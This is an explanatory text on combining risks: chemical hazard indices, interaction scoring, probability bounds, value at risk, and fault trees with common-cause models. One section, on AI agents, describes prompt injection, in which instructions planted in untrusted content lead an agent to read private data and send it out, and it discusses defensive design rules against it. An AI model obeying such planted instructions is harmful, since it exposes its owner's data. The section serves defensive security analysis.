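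### Chemical mixtures and the hazard index

Toxicologists face the same problem when people take in several chemicals at once, but they usually add doses instead of effects. Suppose the harm from a chemical grows with the square of the dose, so that one gram does 1 unit of harm and two grams do 4. Somebody splits two grams evenly between two jars with different labels. Each jar alone does 1 unit of harm and both together do 4, so adding effects would make the chemical appear to interact with itself.

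Dose addition avoids this mistake. The analyst converts each chemical's dose into an equally toxic dose of one reference chemical, adds the converted doses, and reads the effect of the total off the reference chemical's dose-response curve. ATSDR, the US toxic substances agency, calls a mixture dose-additive if its effect equals that of the equivalent dose of the reference chemical alone.

The hazard index applies this idea without needing the whole curve. For each chemical, the assessor divides the exposure by the level considered safe, which gives a hazard quotient (HQ), and then adds the quotients:

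Hazard index = HQ₁ + HQ₂ + … + HQₙ

In April 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency used this method for drinking water. The fact sheet from EPA (2024) sets a limit of 1 for any mixture of two or more of four PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The safe level for one of them, GenX, is 10 parts per trillion. Water with 6 parts per trillion of GenX has a quotient of 0.6, and if it also contains another of the four at half its safe level, the index is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The water exceeds the limit although each chemical passes separately. (In May 2025 EPA announced that it planned to withdraw this limit.)

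An index of 1.1 is a reason to look more closely, but the index isn't a probability, and an index of 2 doesn't mean twice the risk of an index of 1. Adding quotients makes sense only if the chemicals do similar damage, so assessors typically use the index for chemicals that harm the same organ.

### Adjusting the hazard index for interaction

The hazard index leaves out any effect that one chemical has on the toxicity of another. EPA's supplementary guidance, by Choudhury, Cogliano and colleagues (2000), in *Supplementary Guidance for Conducting Health Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures*, offers a modified version that multiplies each quotient by a factor for its interactions:

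Interaction-based index = Σⱼ HQⱼ × Σₖ fⱼₖ × M^(Bⱼₖ × θⱼₖ), where k runs over every chemical except j

The calculation looks at the chemicals in pairs.

1. M is the size of the interaction, meaning how many times more (or less) toxic one chemical makes the other. The default is 5.
2. B is a score for the strength and direction of the evidence. It runs from −1, for firm evidence that the chemicals weaken each other, to +1, for firm evidence that they strengthen each other. A score of 0 leaves the hazard index unchanged.
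3. θ is 1 when the two chemicals have equal quotients and falls towards 0 as one comes to dominate, since a trace of one chemical can hardly change the effect of another. It equals 2 × √(HQⱼ × HQₖ) / (HQⱼ + HQₖ).
4. f is chemical k's share of the hazard from everything except chemical j. With only two chemicals it is always 1.

EPA's default evidence scores are:

| Evidence for the interaction | Greater than additive | Less than additive |
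|---|---|---|
| Clear in direction and relevant to human health | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Shown in live animals, probably relevant to humans | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Plausible, but weakly supported | 0.5 | 0 |
| Insufficient | 0 | 0 |

The scores lean towards caution. Weak evidence can raise the estimated hazard but cannot lower it.

If two chemicals each have a quotient of 0.5, their ordinary index is 1. If animal studies show that they strengthen each other, B is 0.75 and the factor is 5^0.75, which raises the index to 3.34. If animal studies of the same quality show that they weaken each other, the factor is 5^−0.5 and the index falls to 0.45. With quotients of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary index is still 1, but θ drops from 1 to 0.6 and the strengthening interaction raises the index only to 2.06.

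EPA's guidance prefers toxicity data on the mixture itself, then data on a sufficiently similar mixture. If neither is available, the assessor works from the separate chemicals. The interaction-based index then requires evidence about specific pairs of chemicals; otherwise, the ordinary index is the default for chemicals that act alike. The principles in EPA's 1986 *Guidelines for the Health Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures* remain in effect alongside the 2000 document.

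The formula covers only pairs of chemicals, so it misses any danger that appears only when three are combined. When nobody has measured an interaction, the default of 5 largely determines the result. *Evaluation of the Interaction-based Hazard Index Formula Using Data on Four Trihalomethanes* (Hertzberg, Teuschler and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the method on four by-products of water chlorination and recommends improvements.

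### How often mixtures exceed additivity

The ordinary hazard index would be a poor default if strong interactions were common. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, reviewed published tests of chemical pairs and counted a pair as synergistic if the observed effect concentration differed at least twofold from the one predicted by dose addition. By this measure, 7 percent of 194 pesticide pairs, 3 percent of 21 metal pairs and 26 percent of 136 pairs of antifoulants (the chemicals in ship paint that keep barnacles off) were synergistic. The rate across all 351 pairs is about 14 percent.

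The differences between these groups matter more than the average. Assessors of ship paints should expect interactions far more often than assessors of pesticides, and there are too few metal pairs to support a conclusion. The twofold threshold also classes a mixture that is 1.8 times as potent as predicted as additive. That suits a review, since experiments vary by about that much, but it means that "additive" here includes moderate interactions.

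*Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, a 2026 review, cites Cedergreen's work for a synergy rate of about 7 percent, a figure that covers only pesticides. It adds that most reports of synergy come from doses above what people normally encounter, and that researchers favour additive and synergistic effects when choosing what to study. Both points suggest that laboratory rates overstate synergy at everyday exposures. However, the review also cites work by Kortenkamp that found synergy between some PFAS and other hormone-disrupting chemicals at concentrations within the human range.

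So adding doses is a reasonable starting point for most chemical pairs, with exceptions that cluster in particular groups. We can't tell from the toxicology whether the same holds for the attributes of other systems.

### Scoring rules that can express interaction

A risk score can allow for interaction in several ways. The most direct is a product term. If A and S are 1 when a person has the exposure and 0 otherwise, the asbestos figures become

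Relative risk = 1 + 4.17 A + 9.85 S + 38.2 A × S

The last term switches on only when both exposures are present, and its weight is the RERI. Taking logarithms of the relative risk turns multiplication into addition, and the same data then give

ln(relative risk) = 1.64 A + 2.38 S − 0.05 A × S

The product term now almost vanishes. An assessor who adds logarithmic ratings, such as those on the power-of-ten scales in the previous section, is therefore already assuming that the risks multiply, and needs a product term only for departures from multiplication.

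Ten attributes have 1,013 possible interactions, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. Assessors rarely have enough data to estimate a weight for each one, so they have to choose which interactions to include.

A combination rule has the form "if all of these attributes are present, rate the system high", and it overrides the rest of the score. It doesn't depend on the distances between ratings, so it works on scales that only put ratings in order, and an engineer can check it by reading it. But it doesn't flag a system that just misses one condition, however extreme the system's other attributes are.

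The Choquet integral lies between a weighted average and a rule of this kind. It gives a weight to every set of attributes as well as to each attribute alone. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding an attribute to a set can never lower its weight. To score a system, the assessor sorts its ratings from lowest to highest and, starting from zero, multiplies each increase from one rating to the next by the weight of the set of attributes that reach at least the higher rating. The score is the sum of these products.

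Suppose an assessor rates an AI assistant from 0 to 10 on access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate outward. Each attribute alone has weight 0.1, each pair has weight 0.3 and all three together have weight 1. One system has ratings of 9, 6 and 4.

- All three attributes reach 4, which contributes 4 × 1 = 4.
- Only private data and untrusted content go on to 6, which contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.
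- Only private data goes on to 9, which contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

The score is 4.9. Three systems with the same total rating come out quite differently:

| Private data, untrusted content, outward communication | Average | Maximum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 9 | 3.4 |
| 9, 6, 4 | 6.33 | 9 | 4.9 |
| 7, 6, 6 | 6.33 | 7 | 6.1 |

The system that can barely communicate outward scores lowest, because the weights treat the danger as coming from the combination. With other weights, the integral becomes a familiar rule. It is a weighted average if the weight of every set is the sum of its members' weights, the maximum if every non-empty set has weight 1, and the minimum if only the full set has any weight.

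The integral can also correct double counting. If "reads email" and "reads customer records" mostly describe the same danger, the assessor can give each a weight of 0.4 and give the pair the same weight, so that the second attribute adds nothing.

The Choquet integral has a serious limitation for risk scoring because it always lies between the lowest and highest ratings. Three moderate attributes rated 5 can never score more than 5, however disastrous they are together. The integral can represent a danger that requires several attributes at once, but unlike a product term or an override rule, it can't represent a combination that is worse than any of its parts. It also requires a 6 on one attribute to mean as much as a 6 on another. Ten attributes need 1,022 weights, which assessors can cut to 54 by allowing interactions only between pairs. But then the weights of the three pairs among three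 attributes sum to at least 1, so they can't all be as low as the 0.3 in the example.

### Combination rules for AI agents

For AI agents, security specialists have mostly chosen the simple rule. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions someone else has placed in a document, so an outsider may be able to direct it to read private data and send them out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three abilities is missing.

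A sum of attributes handles this badly because different combinations can get the same score. In OWASP's list of ten, an agent with these three attributes scores three points, but so does one that is opaque, unpredictable and equipped with memory, a different problem that needs a different remedy. A threshold at three points would pick out the dangerous combination exactly if the list contained only these three attributes.

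Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state (for example, by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Developers can choose which property to give up. A travel assistant that reads the web and holds personal details can ask for confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant that browses freely can run without access to private data.

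In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it also addresses the damage an agent may do by changing things, whereas the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected that the original diagram marked every pair as safe, since an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm without any private data. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk", and one of its security researchers explained that the second property covers any system that matters, private or not. How risky the rule considers an agent with untrusted content and the ability to change state therefore depends on how strictly the developer defines "sensitive".

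Meta lists further gaps. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a user who approves every request without reading it defeats the supervision. Its criteria are yes-or-no, so a diary and a hospital's patient records count equally as private data. It also applies to one session at a time, so an agent with long-term memory might carry untrusted content from one session into the next, and each session could still pass the check separately.

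Developers often extend agents with add-ons called skills, and each skill may pass a security check that the combination would fail. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub. They used automatic text matching to label each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Individually, 651 skills passed, but 47,075 of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills (22.25 percent) contained a forbidden combination.

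Most of these alarms were false. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 flagged cases, which two language models labeled and a person then checked. After weighting by how common each combination was, about 18 percent were real risks (confidence interval 11 to 27 percent). The most frequent combination, reading files and sending data out, appeared in 72 percent of the flagged pairs, but only 2 of its 20 sampled cases were real risks. Assuming that alarms on the same pair are either all right or all wrong, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of all pairs are risky. They put the upper limit at 6.8 percent.

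Separate checks therefore do miss some dangers, as the rule implied, since every skill in these pairs had passed. But the rule was a poor guide to how many such dangers there are. Much of the error came from the labels. On a sample of 50 skills, the labels from text matching agreed only slightly with a language model's labels for the same capabilities.

A forbidden combination also shows what an agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a flagged pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills. The flagged pair did not make the models comply more often in this test, so a score that treats a forbidden combination as a probability of harm would need separate evidence about the model.

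## How far unknown dependence can move the result

If an assessor knows the probability of each part of a dangerous combination, they can calculate the lowest and highest probability that the parts occur together, even without knowing how the parts depend on each other. The separate probabilities don't determine the exact value within that range, and neither does a rule that flags the combination as dangerous.

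### Bounds from the separate probabilities

Let a and b be the probabilities of events A and B. Both can happen only when A happens and only when B happens, so the chance of both can't exceed the smaller of a and b. For the lower limit, add the two probabilities. The sum counts the cases in which both happen twice, so

P(at least one) = a + b − P(both)

No probability exceeds 1, so P(both) must be at least a + b − 1, and it can't be negative. Putting these limits back into the equation gives limits on the chance of at least one:

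max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, a + b)

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten them without information about the dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, also give narrower bounds for an assessor who knows only the direction of the dependence. For the two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, the results are:

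| What the assessor knows | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the dependence | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| It is not negative | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.0199 |
| It is not positive | 0 to 0.0001 | 0.0199 to 0.02 |
| The failures are independent | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| The correlation is 0.1 | 0.00109 | 0.01891 |

When two failures are rare, positive dependence greatly raises the chance that both happen but lowers the chance of any failure only a little. If two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01, a correlation of 0.1 makes losing both about eleven times as likely as under independence, but cuts the chance of any failure by only 5 percent. These two chances always add up to 0.02, so any probability that positive dependence adds to the first comes off the second. If each failure has probability p, positive dependence can multiply the chance of joint failure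 by up to 1/p and can at most halve the chance of any failure.

Negative dependence can move the result far less than positive dependence can. The lowest possible correlation between two failures this rare is about −0.01, so an analyst who enters −0.1 gets a negative probability of joint failure.

Uncertainty about dependence can also affect the result more than uncertainty about the probabilities. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, one event has a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and another between 0.00025 and 0.00035. If the events are independent, the chance of both is at most 0.000000875. If the analyst assumes nothing about dependence, it could be as high as 0.00035, 400 times as high as the maximum under independence.

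### Many risks, and the value of removing one

The bounds extend to any number of events. The chance of at least one lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of them all (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). For ten risks of 5 percent each, that range is 0.05 to 0.5, and independence gives 0.40. Positive dependence can therefore cut the chance of any event by a factor of eight, while negative dependence can add at most 0.10. If a single event is enough to cause the harm, independence is close to the cautious assumption. If the harm requires all ten, independence gives a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion, far below the upper bound of 1 in 20.

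Existential risks are risks of destroying humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. They belong to the first kind because any one of them is enough to do this. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses how they combine, using the same 10 percent and 20 percent risks as the earlier example.

Ord measures the importance of a risk by how far the total would fall if somebody eliminated it:

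| Relationship | Total risk | Fall from removing the 10% risk | Fall from removing the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Independent | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| Smaller only with larger | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |

The 20 percent risk is twice as important as the smaller risk only in the first row. Under independence it is 2.25 times as important, and in the last row removing the smaller risk does not reduce the total risk. Ord concludes that large risks generally deserve more attention than their probabilities alone suggest.

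The effects grow with the total risk. Four independent risks of 50 percent give a total of 93.75 percent. Removing them one at a time lowers the total to 87.5, 75, 50 and then 0 percent, so the first removal cuts it by about 6 points and the last by 50. The effects are modest at Ord's estimate of the total for the next hundred years, which is about 1 in 6.

Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to be positively correlated, since a well-run world order would handle many of them better than a broken one would. That makes the total risk slightly lower than independence implies. The correlation also makes the table less useful to a policymaker, because the table assumes that removing one risk leaves the other unchanged. Repairing the world order would reduce both at once, which could be worth more than eliminating either.

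### When losses come in different sizes

Dependence leaves the average of a total loss alone if the losses simply add, but it does change the spread. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, follows the rule

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose a bank makes 100 loans of €1,000. Each defaults with probability 4 percent, and the bank then loses the whole amount. The expected loss is €4,000 whether or not the defaults are related. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is €1,960 if the defaults are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, it is about €6,470, because there are 4,950 pairs and each adds twice its covariance to the variance.

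Value at risk behaves more strangely, because it can be lower for a bank that spreads its money less. Each of these loans has a 95 percent value at risk of zero, because it is repaid 96 percent of the time. If two of them are independent, the chance that both are repaid is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 percent. This is below 95 percent, so the pair's value at risk is €1,000, one full loss, even though the separate figures add up to zero. If the two loans always defaulted together, the pair's value at risk would be zero.

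For almost any set of losses, the total's value at risk can exceed the sum of the individual values at risk at some confidence level. Averaging value at risk over every level from 0 to 100 percent gives the mean loss, and the mean of the total equals the sum of the individual means. So if the means are finite and the total's value at risk is below the sum at some levels, it must be above it at others. For the two loans, the total's value at risk is €1,000 above the sum between the 92.16 and 96 percent levels, and €1,000 below it between 96 and 99.84 percent.

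### The worst case for value at risk

Adding the separate values at risk gives the right total when the losses rise and fall in perfect step, which is also when their correlation is highest. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014), a critique of proposed banking rules, warns that the total can exceed this sum under other forms of dependence.

For example, three business lines might each lose nothing in 97 years out of 100. In the other three years, each line loses €1 million once, €2 million once and €6 million once. At the 97.5 percent level, each line's value at risk is €1 million, so the separate values sum to €3 million. If the lines have their mild, medium and severe losses in the same years, the totals are €3 million, €6 million and €18 million, and the value at risk of the total is also €3 million. If each bad year instead brings one mild, one medium and one severe loss, the total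 is €9 million in all three years, and its value at risk is €9 million, three times the sum of the separate values.

The three bad years cost a total of €27 million in both cases. Value at risk depends only on the smallest of those three losses, so it is highest when the total is spread equally across the years.

Three rows are easy to arrange by hand. With ten risks and 20 rows there are about 10¹⁶⁵ arrangements, according to Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2015), in *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk*, and real applications use far more rows. The rearrangement algorithm looks for a good one without trying them all:

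1. Choose a confidence level, such as 99 percent. For each risk, list evenly spaced points from the worst 1 percent of its distribution. Each list becomes a column of a table.
2. Shuffle each column at random.
3. Take one column and reorder it, so that its largest loss goes in the row where the other columns have the smallest total, its second largest goes with the second smallest total, and so on.
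4. Do the same with each column in turn, and keep going until the smallest row total stops rising.
5. Use that smallest row total as the estimate of the worst value at risk.

Starting from the three business lines in perfect step (and skipping the shuffle), the algorithm runs like this:

| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 + 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 + 6 + 6 | 3 |
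| Reorder first column | 6 + 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 1 + 6 + 6 | 6 |
| Reorder second column | 6 + 2 + 1 | 2 + 6 + 2 | 1 + 1 + 6 | 8 |
| Third column needs no change | 6 + 2 + 1 | 2 + 6 + 2 | 1 + 1 + 6 | 8 |
| Reorder first column again | 6 + 2 + 1 | 1 + 6 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 6 | 9 |

For the best case, the analyst lists the losses below the confidence level and tries to make the largest row total as small as possible.

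Hofert and colleagues point out that the algorithm can stop short of the true worst case, and the random shuffle only makes this less likely. Aas and Puccetti (2014), in *Bounds on total economic capital*, tested it on six identical risks, for which an exact formula exists. The result was within 0.7 percent of the exact answer with 100 rows and within 0.01 percent with 10,000. No such check exists for a mixture of different risks.

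Two published cases show how much the width of the range can vary. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* considers eight identical risks, each with a 1/(1 + x)² chance of a loss above x, a pattern typical of rare but enormous losses. Aas and Puccetti studied six types of risk at DNB, Norway's largest bank.

| Value at risk of the total | Eight identical risks, 99.9% | DNB, 99.97%, billion kroner |
|---|---|---|
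| Best case | 31 | 62.2 |
| Independence | – | 66.2 |
| DNB's own model | – | 77.9 |
| Sum of the parts | 245 | 93.8 |
| Worst case | 465 | 105.9 |

For the eight risks, the worst case is 15 times the best, and with 56 such risks it is 65 times the best. Banks often add up the individual values at risk and deduct 10 to 30 percent for diversification. For the eight risks this gives between 170 and 220, less than half the worst case. For DNB the worst case is only 1.7 times the best, mainly because credit risk, with a value at risk of 61.9 billion kroner, largely determines the total for its six risks. The worst case is still 36 percent above the bank's own figure, which assumes a dependence structure that DNB chose by expert opinion because it lacked data.

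Adding up the expected shortfalls of the separate risks gives a quick upper bound on the worst value at risk, without an algorithm. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases beyond the confidence level. For the eight risks, the sum is 498, close to the true worst value at risk of 465, and with many risks the two are nearly equal.

### Why varying the correlation is not enough

An analyst who doesn't know how the risks depend on each other will often rerun the model with correlations from −1 to 1 and report the range of results. That range can be much too narrow, as Ferson and colleagues show using probability bounds analysis, which applies the Fréchet bounds to whole distributions.

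Instead of one curve for the chance that a loss stays at or below each size, the analyst draws two, far enough apart to enclose every curve that fits the evidence. The pair is called a probability box. Let F(x) be the chance that X is at most x, and G(y) the chance that Y is at most y. To bound the chance that X + Y is at most z, split z into any two parts x and y:

- If X is at most x and Y is at most y, their total is at most z. By the lower Fréchet bound, this has a chance of at least F(x) + G(y) − 1.
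- If the total is at most z, then X is at most x or Y is at most y. By the upper bound, this has a chance of at most F(x) + G(y).

Both statements hold for every split, so the analyst uses the split that gives the tightest limit.

In one example, X and Y are each equally likely to take any value from 2 to 13. Splitting 20 into any x and y within that range gives F(x) + G(y) = 16/11, so the chance that the total stays below 20 is at least 16/11 − 1 = 5/11, and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 6/11, or 55 percent. In a simulation that varies the correlation, the chance of reaching 20 is 0 at a correlation of −1, 15 percent under independence and 27 percent at 1. An analyst relying on this simulation would report a maximum of 27 percent, half the true limit.

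The missing cases resemble the business lines that take turns. Suppose that whenever X is above 7, Y equals 20 − X, and otherwise both are below 7. The total then equals 20 with probability 6/11, although the correlation is only 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the low values pair up. A standard simulation could include the same correlation and still miss this pattern, because it produces only one of the many patterns with that correlation. *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* (Ferson and Hajagos, 2006) concludes more generally that even correlations of 1 and −1 do not give the limits of the result when the dependence can be nonlinear.

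### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A range from 31 to 465 is of little use to a bank that has to set aside a definite sum. Partial knowledge of the dependence can narrow the range, but the most commonly available kinds help less than one would expect. Ferson and colleagues bounded the total of two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. Knowing that the correlation was zero did not improve the bounds in the tails at all, and knowing it was 0.5 barely improved them. Knowing that the dependence was positive helped more, though its effect was smallest in the tails.

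Aas and Puccetti go further and state that a worst case with zero correlation always exists. The worst case determines only how the extreme losses combine, so the analyst can arrange the ordinary losses to cancel the correlation that the extremes create. They also report that knowing the variance of the total tightens the bounds considerably. Zero correlation between every pair fixes that variance, so the two claims conflict unless the first is limited to cases where ordinary losses vary enough to cancel the correlation. The three business lines lose nothing in ordinary years, so their ordinary losses cannot cancel it. If the lines are uncorrelated, the total has a standard deviation of €1.1 million, and Cantelli's inequality (a general limit on how far a quantity can stray above its mean) caps the value at risk at €7.1 million instead of €9 million.

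It also helps to know the dependence within subgroups of risks, as Aas and Puccetti mention. Bernard and Vanduffel (2016), in *Risk Aggregation and Diversification*, suggest trusting a fitted model where data are plentiful and applying bounds only elsewhere. The more of the model an analyst trusts, the narrower the range becomes, down to a single answer with full trust. This is a sensible compromise, but data are scarcest for extreme losses, where the model matters most. An analyst can also assume independence for pairs with good reason to be independent and use bounds for the doubtful ones. If one of two quantities is known only to lie in some interval, learning their dependence usually wouldn't narrow the range of the total.

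Ferson and colleagues recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and narrowing the bounds as evidence arrives, so that wide bounds prompt people to collect more. Ord suggests starting from independence when no connection is apparent, then checking how far correlation would change the answer. For Ord's two risks, the choice makes little difference, since independence gives 28 percent and the bounds run from 20 to 30 percent. For the two safeguards, an assessor who starts from independence and skips the check could understate the chance of losing both by a factor of 100.

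## Fault trees and shared causes

An assessor who knows how a system's parts fit together can often estimate the combined risk more precisely than bounds allow, because the design shows which failures can happen at once. Engineers record this knowledge in a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into the combinations of smaller failures that produce it. They first used the method in 1961 to study faults in a missile launch control system.

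### Building a tree

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, works through an automatic shut-off system for an industrial plant. Three sensors (S1, S2 and S3) detect the hazard, a small computer (L1) and a relay (R1) pass on the signal, and two valves (V1 and V2) contain the hazard. The analyst starts from the top event, which here is that the system fails to act, and works downwards:

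1. The system fails if both detection paths fail or both valves fail. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them.
2. Losing the valves takes a failure of V1 and of V2, so an AND gate joins those two.
3. An AND gate also joins the two detection paths. One path fails if S1, S2 or L1 fails, and the other fails if S3 or R1 fails, so each path has an OR gate of its own.

The failures at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down any further, are the basic events. This tree has seven.

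A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an OR gate go into separate groups, and the inputs of an AND gate stay together.

| Step | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | both paths fail; both valves fail |
| 2 | path 1 + path 2; V1 + V2 |
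| 3 | S1 + path 2; S2 + path 2; L1 + path 2; V1 + V2 |
| 4 | S1 + S3; S1 + R1; S2 + S3; S2 + R1; L1 + S3; L1 + R1; V1 + V2 |

Next, each basic event needs a probability. A valve failure can go unnoticed until the yearly test, so a broken valve stays broken for half a year on average. At 1.5 failures per million hours, each valve is out of action about 0.655 percent of the time. The same reasoning gives 0.088 percent for each sensor. Jahanian uses 0.056 percent for the computer. The relay's probability is almost zero because its faults show up at once.

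The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set, then applies the formula for "at least one" across the sets:

| Minimal cut set | Probability, per million |
|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 42.9 |
| S1 and S3 | 0.77 |
| S2 and S3 | 0.77 |
| L1 and S3 | 0.49 |
| R1 with S1, S2 or L1 (three sets) | 0.001 in total |
| System fails | 45.0 |

The valves account for about 95 percent of the total, so better sensors would hardly make the system safer.

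### An event in two branches

This calculation multiplies probabilities within a cut set, which assumes that V1 and V2 fail independently. It then combines the sets as if they were independent of one another, although S3 appears in three of them.

Treating overlapping cut sets as independent slightly overstates the risk. Suppose a warehouse burns down if a fire starts and either the alarm or the sprinkler is broken. The yearly chance of a fire is 1 percent, the alarm is broken 20 percent of the time and the sprinkler 30 percent. The two cut sets have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.003, and the formula combines them to just under 0.0050, as if they involved separate fires. Since both sets include the same fire, the analyst can factor it out and multiply by its probability once at the end, as Jahanian recommends. This gives 0.01 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.0044.

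Treating the inputs to an AND gate as independent when they share a cause can miss most of the risk. Suppose each of two pumps stops if it has a fault of its own, with probability 0.009, or if their shared power supply fails, with probability 0.001. An analyst who works up the tree gate by gate gives each pump a probability of about 0.01 and multiplies these to get 0.0001 for losing both. But the tree has two minimal cut sets, the power failure, which stops both pumps by itself, and a separate fault in each pump. The chance of losing both is therefore 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0011, eleven times the first figure.

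A fault tree can handle a shared cause correctly only if the analyst has drawn it as its own basic event.

### The beta-factor model

A shared power supply is easy to draw in a fault tree, but it is harder to list every other way two similar pumps might fail together, such as a design flaw, the wrong grease or a technician who repeats the same mistake on both. Engineers usually add a separate basic event for each cause they know about and one more for all the other shared causes.

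The beta-factor model sets the probability of that extra event. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables the whole group. If each component fails with probability q, the shared event has probability βq and each component's own failure has probability (1 − β)q. For n components:

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared event has probability 0.001 and each separate failure 0.009. These are the same numbers as for the pumps, so both safeguards fail with probability 0.0011. Adding more copies barely changes this:

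| Copies | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 0.00020 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |

A third copy helps only when the first two fail for separate reasons, because a shared cause disables all three. At a beta of 0.1, separate reasons account for 7 percent of the first two copies' joint failures. Two copies with a beta of 0.01 are one-fifth as likely to fail together as four copies with a beta of 0.1. Making the copies less alike is therefore often better than adding more, for example by buying from another manufacturer or using a separate maintenance crew.

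In Jahanian's example, where the two valves are identical, applying the model with a beta of 0.1 raises the calculated chance of system failure from 45 to about 690 per million, a factor of 15.

### The alpha-factor model

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, calls the beta factor model the most basic common-cause model, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. This assumption is harmless for a pair, but in a group of three or more, a shared cause may disable only some of the components. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* describes how a program handles a group of four by replacing each component's failure with an OR gate over that component's own fault and every shared event that includes it. A group of four has 15 possible events (4 single failures, 6 pairs, 4 triples and the loss of all four), and each component belongs to eight of them.

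The alpha-factor model estimates the probabilities of shared-cause failures from counts of failure events. The factor αₖ is the fraction of those events in which exactly k components of a group fail. Suppose engineers record 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, of which 95 involve one pump, 3 involve two and 2 involve all three. Then α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. These events include 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures, so a given pump failure occurs alone in 95 of 107 cases, as part of a pair in 6 and as part of a triple in 6.

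If each pump fails with probability 0.01, the chance that one particular pump fails alone is 0.0089. The chance that a pump fails as part of a pair is 0.00056, split equally between its two possible partners, so each particular pair has 0.00028. The triple has 0.00056. For a group of m components, the general formula is

Qₖ = k / C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₖ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ) × Q

where Q is the probability that a component fails for any reason, Qₖ is the probability of the event that disables k particular components, and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1.

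In the same data, 12 of the 107 pump failures have a shared cause, so beta is 0.112. The two models then disagree, in opposite directions:

| Outcome | Alpha-factor model | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| All three pumps fail | 0.00057 | 0.00112 |
| At least two fail | 0.00164 | 0.00136 |

The beta-factor model overstates the chance of losing all three pumps by a factor of two, but it understates the risk to a plant that needs two of its three pumps, because it leaves out causes that disable exactly two.

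The formula above applies when a plant tests all the pumps together. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) notes that the guidance distinguishes this from staggered testing, where the plant tests the components at different times. The related Multiple Greek Letter model expresses the same information as a chain of conditional probabilities. In the example, a failure has a shared cause with probability 12/107, and a shared cause reaches the third pump with probability 6/12.

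### Where the numbers come from

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen, brought fault trees into the risk analysis of whole nuclear plants. Its analysts had little data on shared causes. Where they suspected one, they took the geometric mean of the joint failure probability under independence and the upper Fréchet bound. For the two safeguards this gives √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, which is close to the beta-factor result. The agreement is a coincidence, because the rule implies a beta of about √q for a failure probability q. Two parts that each fail 1 time in 10,000 therefore get a beta of 0.01 however much they have in common.

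Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor in the mid-1970s, and models with more parameters followed in the 1980s. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that US nuclear risk assessments now mostly use the alpha-factor or Multiple Greek Letter model.

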